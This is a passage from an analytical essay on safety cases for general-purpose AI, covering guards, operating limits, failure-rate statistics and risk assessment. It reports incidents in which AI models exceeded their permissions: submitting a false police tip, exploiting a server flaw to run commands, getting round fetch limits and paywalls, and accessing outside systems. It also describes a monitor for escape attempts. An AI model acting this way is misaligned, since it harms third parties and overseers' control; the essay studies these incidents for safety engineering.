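A general-purpose guard also lacks context. If someone asks a model to improve an essay, the guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the company that builds an application to add guards suited to that use, and the model's developer to provide the interfaces those guards need. Their position partly agrees with Khlaaf's, because a guard is easier to design once the use is known.

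Some outputs are easy to check. If a model proposes a timetable and a reliable program confirms that it meets every requirement, it does not matter how the model found it. For decisions about people, the system can process the same case several times, changing the race or gender each time, and compare the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives only weak assurance, but it could reveal some bias without requiring anyone to understand the model.

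They also describe language models as "model-free", meaning that the models have no explicit representation of how the world works, and expect serious failures to continue. This description is harder to defend now that language models can steer simulated humanoids through rooms they have not seen before. The argument for guards does not depend on it, only on nobody being able to show in advance how rarely the model will fail.

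#### What remains of UL 4600

Bloomfield and Rushby cite UL 4600 mainly for its extensive requirements on safety performance indicators. Their example is a rule that a self-driving car should stay a metre away from pedestrians. The software that checks such limits during operation can also trigger a guard, so field feedback is part of their method.

The other comparisons are also interpretations. Their concept of hazard is as broad as UL 4600's in one important respect, because it includes unexpected interactions between components that all work as intended. Their arguments cover the whole system, which they sometimes define broadly enough to include society. Unlike UL 4600, they have no general requirement to justify exclusions, but a guard can enforce an exclusion, as the drone's guard does.

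Bloomfield and Rushby give little credit to the AI component's own performance. A UL 4600 developer can use a low rate of missed pedestrians as an important part of the safety argument, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would want the car to remain safe even if that rate turned out to be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby also disagree with Koopman about the form of the argument. In a *deductive* argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Koopman holds that a safety case for a self-driving car cannot be deductive because nobody can fully predict an open world. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that it can be, provided the developer states each uncertainty as a known weakness and then monitors it or accepts the risk. In the snow example, the developer would have to state as a premise that the car notices 99 snowfalls in 100. This makes the weak point easier to find, but it doesn't address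 hazards that nobody has thought of.

#### Where no simple guard exists

The main objection is that guards work best for tasks that are easy to check, but people often want a general-purpose model for tasks that are hard to check. A pharmacy program can enforce a maximum dose, but no comparable program can decide whether a model gave good advice to someone whose marriage is failing. Recognising help with a biological weapon is also difficult, because a user can phrase the request in many ways and spread it over a series of innocent-looking questions.

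Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards often need AI and that both guards and better models are therefore necessary. They suggest arranging AI-based guards in layers, with simpler ones behind them. Engineers can also change the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track, for example, does not need to recognise cyclists. If a failure is tolerable, the operator can plan for recovery instead of trying to prevent every error.

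This reply is convincing for the shuttle and the dosing assistant, but less so for a chatbot, because restricting it to checkable tasks would remove much of what makes a general-purpose model useful. Guards also require someone to control the model's surroundings. The hospital can place a program between the model and the patient, but a developer has nowhere to put one when people download the model and run it on their own computers.

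## What the disagreement turns on: operating limits and measurable risk

The hospital's assistant exists to suggest doses of medicine. People also ask general chatbots about doses, and a chatbot's developer may prefer to exclude the subject. UL 4600's method allows an exclusion if the developer can justify it. For a general-purpose model, the justification depends on whether the developer can state and enforce the model's operating limits, and whether anyone can list the remaining hazards and measure their risk.

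All three views of what the safety case should be about depend on whether the model can be kept within operating limits and whether its risk can be measured. A case for one defined use means little if the model operates outside that use, and a guard has to detect when it does. A limit on catastrophic risk is meaningless unless someone can estimate that risk.

### Excluding dosing advice

A developer who excludes unpaved roads can rely partly on a geofence, which the car can check from its position alone. A conversation has no equivalent of position, so the chatbot's developer has to define "dosing advice" in words and build a filter that recognises it. Koopman (2024) raises the same issue for safety cases in general, asking who or what enforces the operating limits.

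Even the definition is difficult. A nursing student may paste in an exam question about a 70 kg patient, someone with diabetes may want a spreadsheet that converts grams of carbohydrate into units of insulin, and a traveller may want a cough syrup label translated. Each answer could determine how much medicine somebody takes, but a chatbot that refused all three would be much less useful.

Suppose the developer settles on a definition, and the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 1,000 asks for a dose. The filter catches 99% of these requests and wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

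| Per day | Dosing requests | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Refused | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Answered | 1,000 | 99,800,100 |

Half of the filter's refusals are mistakes, despite its apparent accuracy, because ordinary conversations are so much more common than dosing requests. The developer could make the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more dosing requests.

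The developer must also argue that refusing is safe. A car that stops in its lane when it meets snow can cause a collision, and a chatbot that declines to answer can leave a parent at 3 a.m. not knowing whether a feverish child may have another spoonful. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the chatbot's doses would be dangerously wrong, and that 1 in 20 people who receive a wrong dose would take it without checking. Without the exclusion, the chatbot would harm

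100,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 100 people a day.

With the exclusion, the chatbot answers only the 1,000 requests it misses, and those answers harm one person a day. But if 1 in 1,000 of the people it refuses comes to harm for lack of an answer, that adds another 99 a day, and the exclusion achieves nothing. If refusal harms only 1 in 10,000, the total falls to about 11 a day, and the exclusion is clearly worthwhile.

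The developer can reduce the harm from refusals by designing them better. For example, the chatbot could give the number of a poison helpline, tell the user where to find the dose on the packet and recognise an overdose as an emergency. The developer would still need evidence about what users do next, and a chatbot company seldom learns whether the user rang the helpline.

Engineers may underrate the filter because it looks like an accessory. Under ISO 26262, a component with a low enough rating needs only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a persistent misunderstanding that such components cannot cause hazards through functional insufficiencies. AI components with this rating often escape rigorous evaluation, although small inaccuracies or biased training data can make them dangerous. A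 filter that understands requests better in English than in Tagalog would be an example.

### The false police tip

The limits are harder to set when the model can act as well as answer. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use, against the company's intentions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

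- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

The best-known case belongs to the second category. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the page did not contain a description of the killer.

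The model's instructions banned it from making destructive submissions, making purchases, logging in, opening accounts and giving out personal data. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

Nobody noticed the false tip for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones, such as the web-page task, until last. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the test that day and told the police on 7 October. The notification email had gone to the police department's spam folder, and no detective had seen it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must keep their systems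 from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. That seems right for the tip, though largely because of the spam filter. A false sighting that reached a detective could have wasted days or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

### Whether a hazard analysis would have covered it

None of the four standards applies to a software agent on the web, but their concepts of hazard can still be used to analyze the case. The entries below are interpretations.

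| Standard | Would its concept of hazard have called for analysing false submissions beforehand? |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, if the harm counts, since a hazard is any potential source of harm. The standard's requirements would then apply only to protections, such as a program that blocks submissions. |
| ISO 26262 | Only if the team had listed "submits a form" as a malfunction, which is unlikely when no instruction forbids it. |
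| ISO 21448 | Yes, if the harm counts. The missing rule is an insufficiency of specification, and a page with a tip form is the triggering condition. |
| UL 4600 | Yes, if the harm counts. Random websites are about as unstructured as an environment can be, and the developer must consider what the agent may meet there. |

A false tip that misleads the police may not count as a harm under ISO 26262 or UL 4600. ISO 26262 recognises only injury and damage to health, and UL 4600's definition of loss doesn't explicitly include this kind of harm. An analyst would have to trace the consequences further, to a killer who stays free or a wrongful arrest that turns violent. Koopman and Widen's proposed definition of loss, which includes negative effects on society, would cover the false tip directly.

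UL 4600's exception for road tests that rely on a human behind the wheel would not have covered the web-page test, because apparently nobody was watching it.

A concept that calls for an analysis doesn't guarantee a good one. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was already a short hazard list, and it had a gap. An analyst who asked which actions on a web page nobody can undo would probably have thought of the "submit" button within minutes. The analyst might still have judged the risk too small to matter, since few web pages lead to the police. But if 1 page in 10,000 had such a form and the test visited 100,000 pages, the model would meet about ten of them. (Both numbers are invented.)

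### Malfunction or missing limit

One can describe the false tip as a malfunction, because Anthropic did not want its model to lie to the police. On this view, the model has a defect that the company should repair. Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", the model's tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task, and is changing its training to reduce this.

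The other view is that the model performed its task capably on a page where it should not have been operating. Its task was to think of something a visitor might do on the page and do it. It read the page, identified the form's purpose and wrote a plausible entry. Its instructions had not ruled out this kind of page. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but says further analysis may change its view.

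The cases in the report differ on this point. In a related test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. This violated an explicit instruction, so it is a malfunction on almost any reading. It also resembles a car misjudging the distance to a stop line, because Claude was mistaken about its surroundings.

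The university server case is nearly the opposite. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and exploited the flaw to run commands. Each step took skill, so if this was a malfunction, it was an error of judgement about what the task permitted.

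The second view seems to fit the police tip better, because the instructions did not rule out the action. But "intent" is ambiguous here, as in the case of the camera that misses a pedestrian, because it could mean Anthropic's instructions, which permitted the submission, or its broader wishes, which surely did not.

How developers describe the failure affects how they fix it. A developer who sees a malfunction will retrain the model and measure whether the behaviour becomes rarer, while one who sees a missing limit will restrict what the model can do, because a more skilled model with no better judgement would only have written a more convincing tip. Anthropic changed its training and also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company concedes it cannot currently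 rely on alignment training alone.

Blocking internet access is one of the few limits on a general-purpose model that work like a geofence, because software outside the model can enforce it without understanding what the model is doing. This limit can still fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The misconfiguration was a fault in the everyday sense, the kind of problem that ISO 26262's methods handle well.

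Many uses need internet access, and for those the operating limit has to depend on what the model does online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the false tip, since internet access was part of that test and typing into a form does not look like an escape. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. This is encouraging, but the tools have not yet encountered a case their designers did not already know about.

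### The rule of three

If a developer cannot keep a model away from every dangerous situation, the developer has to show that the model rarely does harm in them. The simplest way is to run many trials and count the failures. If there are none, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the true failure rate.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

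(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect record over 300 trials shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

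The rule relies on three assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- *Independence.* If a developer runs 1,000 test questions 3,000 times each, it has three million trials but has learned very little about the millionth question.
- *Detection.* Somebody has to notice each failure. If the people or programs that check the results miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. A developer who had counted failures in the web-page test in August would have recorded none in Philadelphia.
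- *Representativeness.* The trials have to resemble real use, with each kind of situation about as common in the tests as it will be after release.

A chatbot company can collect trials much faster than a carmaker. At 100 million conversations a day, it collects three million in 43 minutes. For frequent and moderately harmful mistakes, such as wrong doses, the company may therefore be in a better position than Waymo was before its first deployment, if it can check the answers.

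### What the trials should represent

"Representative" has a fairly clear meaning for robotaxis in a mapped city. A company can record how many trips people take on each street, at each hour and in each kind of weather. If 10% of real trips but only 2% of test trips take place in rain, the company can test more in rain or give those trips five times the weight. The heavy tail of rare hazards is still a problem, and the city keeps changing, but engineers can agree on what counts as a random future trip and debate how well the tests cover it.

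For a model with open-ended uses, there is no comparable list of streets. Suppose a developer tests its filter on three million dosing requests without a single miss and claims a rate below one in a million. If 1% of real requests arrive as photographs of handwritten notes, the tests contained none, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of these, then the overall rate is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,

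or ten times the claimed limit. The arithmetic of the rule was correct, but the tests represented the wrong requests.

People also change what they ask in response to the model, whereas snow does not adapt to a car. A user whose request is refused can reword it and, if the new version works, post it online. A failure that occurred once in a million conversations on Monday may therefore occur thousands of times on Friday.

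Anthropic's published figures show how much a rate depends on the choice of trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorized access. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, so Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million.

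| What happened | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions in the UK test | 43 runs | About 1 in 5 |
| Unauthorized access, first scan | 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Unauthorized access, wide search | 481 million transcripts, many from unrelated tests and training | 1 in 120 million |

The UK test concerned a different kind of event. The last two rows describe almost the same incidents, but their rates differ by a factor of about 2,500. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to break into anything, so the low rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has the chance. The rate of 1 in 5 would be just as misleading for a hospital whose assistant has no internet access.

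Someone who thinks risk is measurable can reply that this is a reason to define the use first and then measure its risk, as Khlaaf recommends. The hospital can do that by sampling its own nurses' requests, but it is harder for the company that sells the model to everyone, because next year's uses may not exist yet.

### Attempts to quantify the risk

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight faced a similar shortage of data, since nobody can run three million reactors to see how many melt down. They developed *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the method to general-purpose models. An assessor works roughly as follows:

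1. Go through a classification of the model's abilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect, and look for hazards in each.
2. Trace the steps by which each hazard could lead to harm, working both forwards from the model and backwards from the harm.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and write down the evidence and assumptions.
4. Combine the estimates into a report card, which a workbook does automatically.

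The method needed adapting because an engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change a model's behaviour, and the model may fail in ways that no diagram included. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for broad probability bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, instead of exact probabilities.

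Bands are more honest than false precision, but they widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. Take three steps towards a harmful dose, with invented bands:

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses the request. | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The answer is dangerously wrong. | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The user takes the dose without checking. | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
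| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

At 100,000 requests a day, the result ranges from one person harmed every 100 days to ten a day. This range is still useful because it rules out that harm practically never happens and shows which steps most need better data. But a developer with a limit of one person harmed a month could not use it to tell whether the chatbot meets that limit.

The bands also come from the assessor's judgement, so another assessor might choose different ones. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, criticize companies' usual practice of scoring likelihood and impact by intuition. They point out that teams have an incentive to call a risk manageable, since a high rating may delay the release. They propose replacing this guess with 64 factors that someone can observe or document. For example, the team checks whether anyone has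 tested for bias and whether the application is new, instead of estimating how likely a biased decision is.

This would suit the hospital, since Murphy and Matthews designed their list of risks for organizations outside the technology industry. Two assessors are also more likely to agree on whether a test took place than on a probability. However, a score obtained by adding up factors can only show that one system looks riskier than another. It can't show how many patients either will harm, because it isn't a frequency.

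For the gravest risks, a developer may avoid numbers altogether. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's deployed models act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". The evaluator METR reviewed the report independently.

A verbal rating such as "very low" may be fairer than a number that no test supports, but nobody can add such ratings together and compare the total with a limit. This is a serious difficulty because UL 4600 defines safety by the risk of the whole item. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an exact objective, a chance below 1 in 10 million per year, but no method described here could show that a model meets it.

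### Evidence that would change minds

People who doubt that a model's limits are enforceable should reconsider if outside tests on real conversations show that a filter rarely misses a dosing request, rarely blocks anything else, and stays this accurate after updates and determined attempts to get past it. If new wordings keep getting through at the same rate no matter how many the developer blocks, those who think the limits are enforceable should reconsider.

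The dispute over the police tip is partly testable too. Anthropic could rerun the web-page task offline, on copies of real pages, with one added sentence that forbids submitting forms. If the submissions stopped, the main problem would have been the missing limit. If they continued on pages that the model had clearly understood, "malfunction" would describe them better.

The most informative evidence on measurement would be predictions that a developer makes before release and checks afterwards. For example, a developer might predict that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its hospital assistant's suggestions will be dangerously wrong. Pharmacists could then check 30,000 randomly chosen suggestions, which at a minute each would take 500 hours, an amount of work a company can pay for. If such predictions held over several releases and hospitals, critics would have to accept that the tests were representative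 enough for this use. Supporters would have to accept that the tests were not representative enough if most of the errors were of kinds that nobody had listed.

Probabilistic risk assessment could be tested in a similar way. Two teams could assess the same model independently, and a third party could compare their bands. Estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000 would suggest that the numbers depend more on the assessors than on the model. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both teams might have overlooked the same thing.

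Nobody can check a prediction about catastrophes in this way, because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable. A developer can only test the earlier steps in the chain, such as how often a model gets past an operating limit when it has the chance, and count the near misses. Someone who considers the risk unmeasurable could accept all those results and still doubt any estimate of how often a near miss would become a disaster, because there are no data on that last step.
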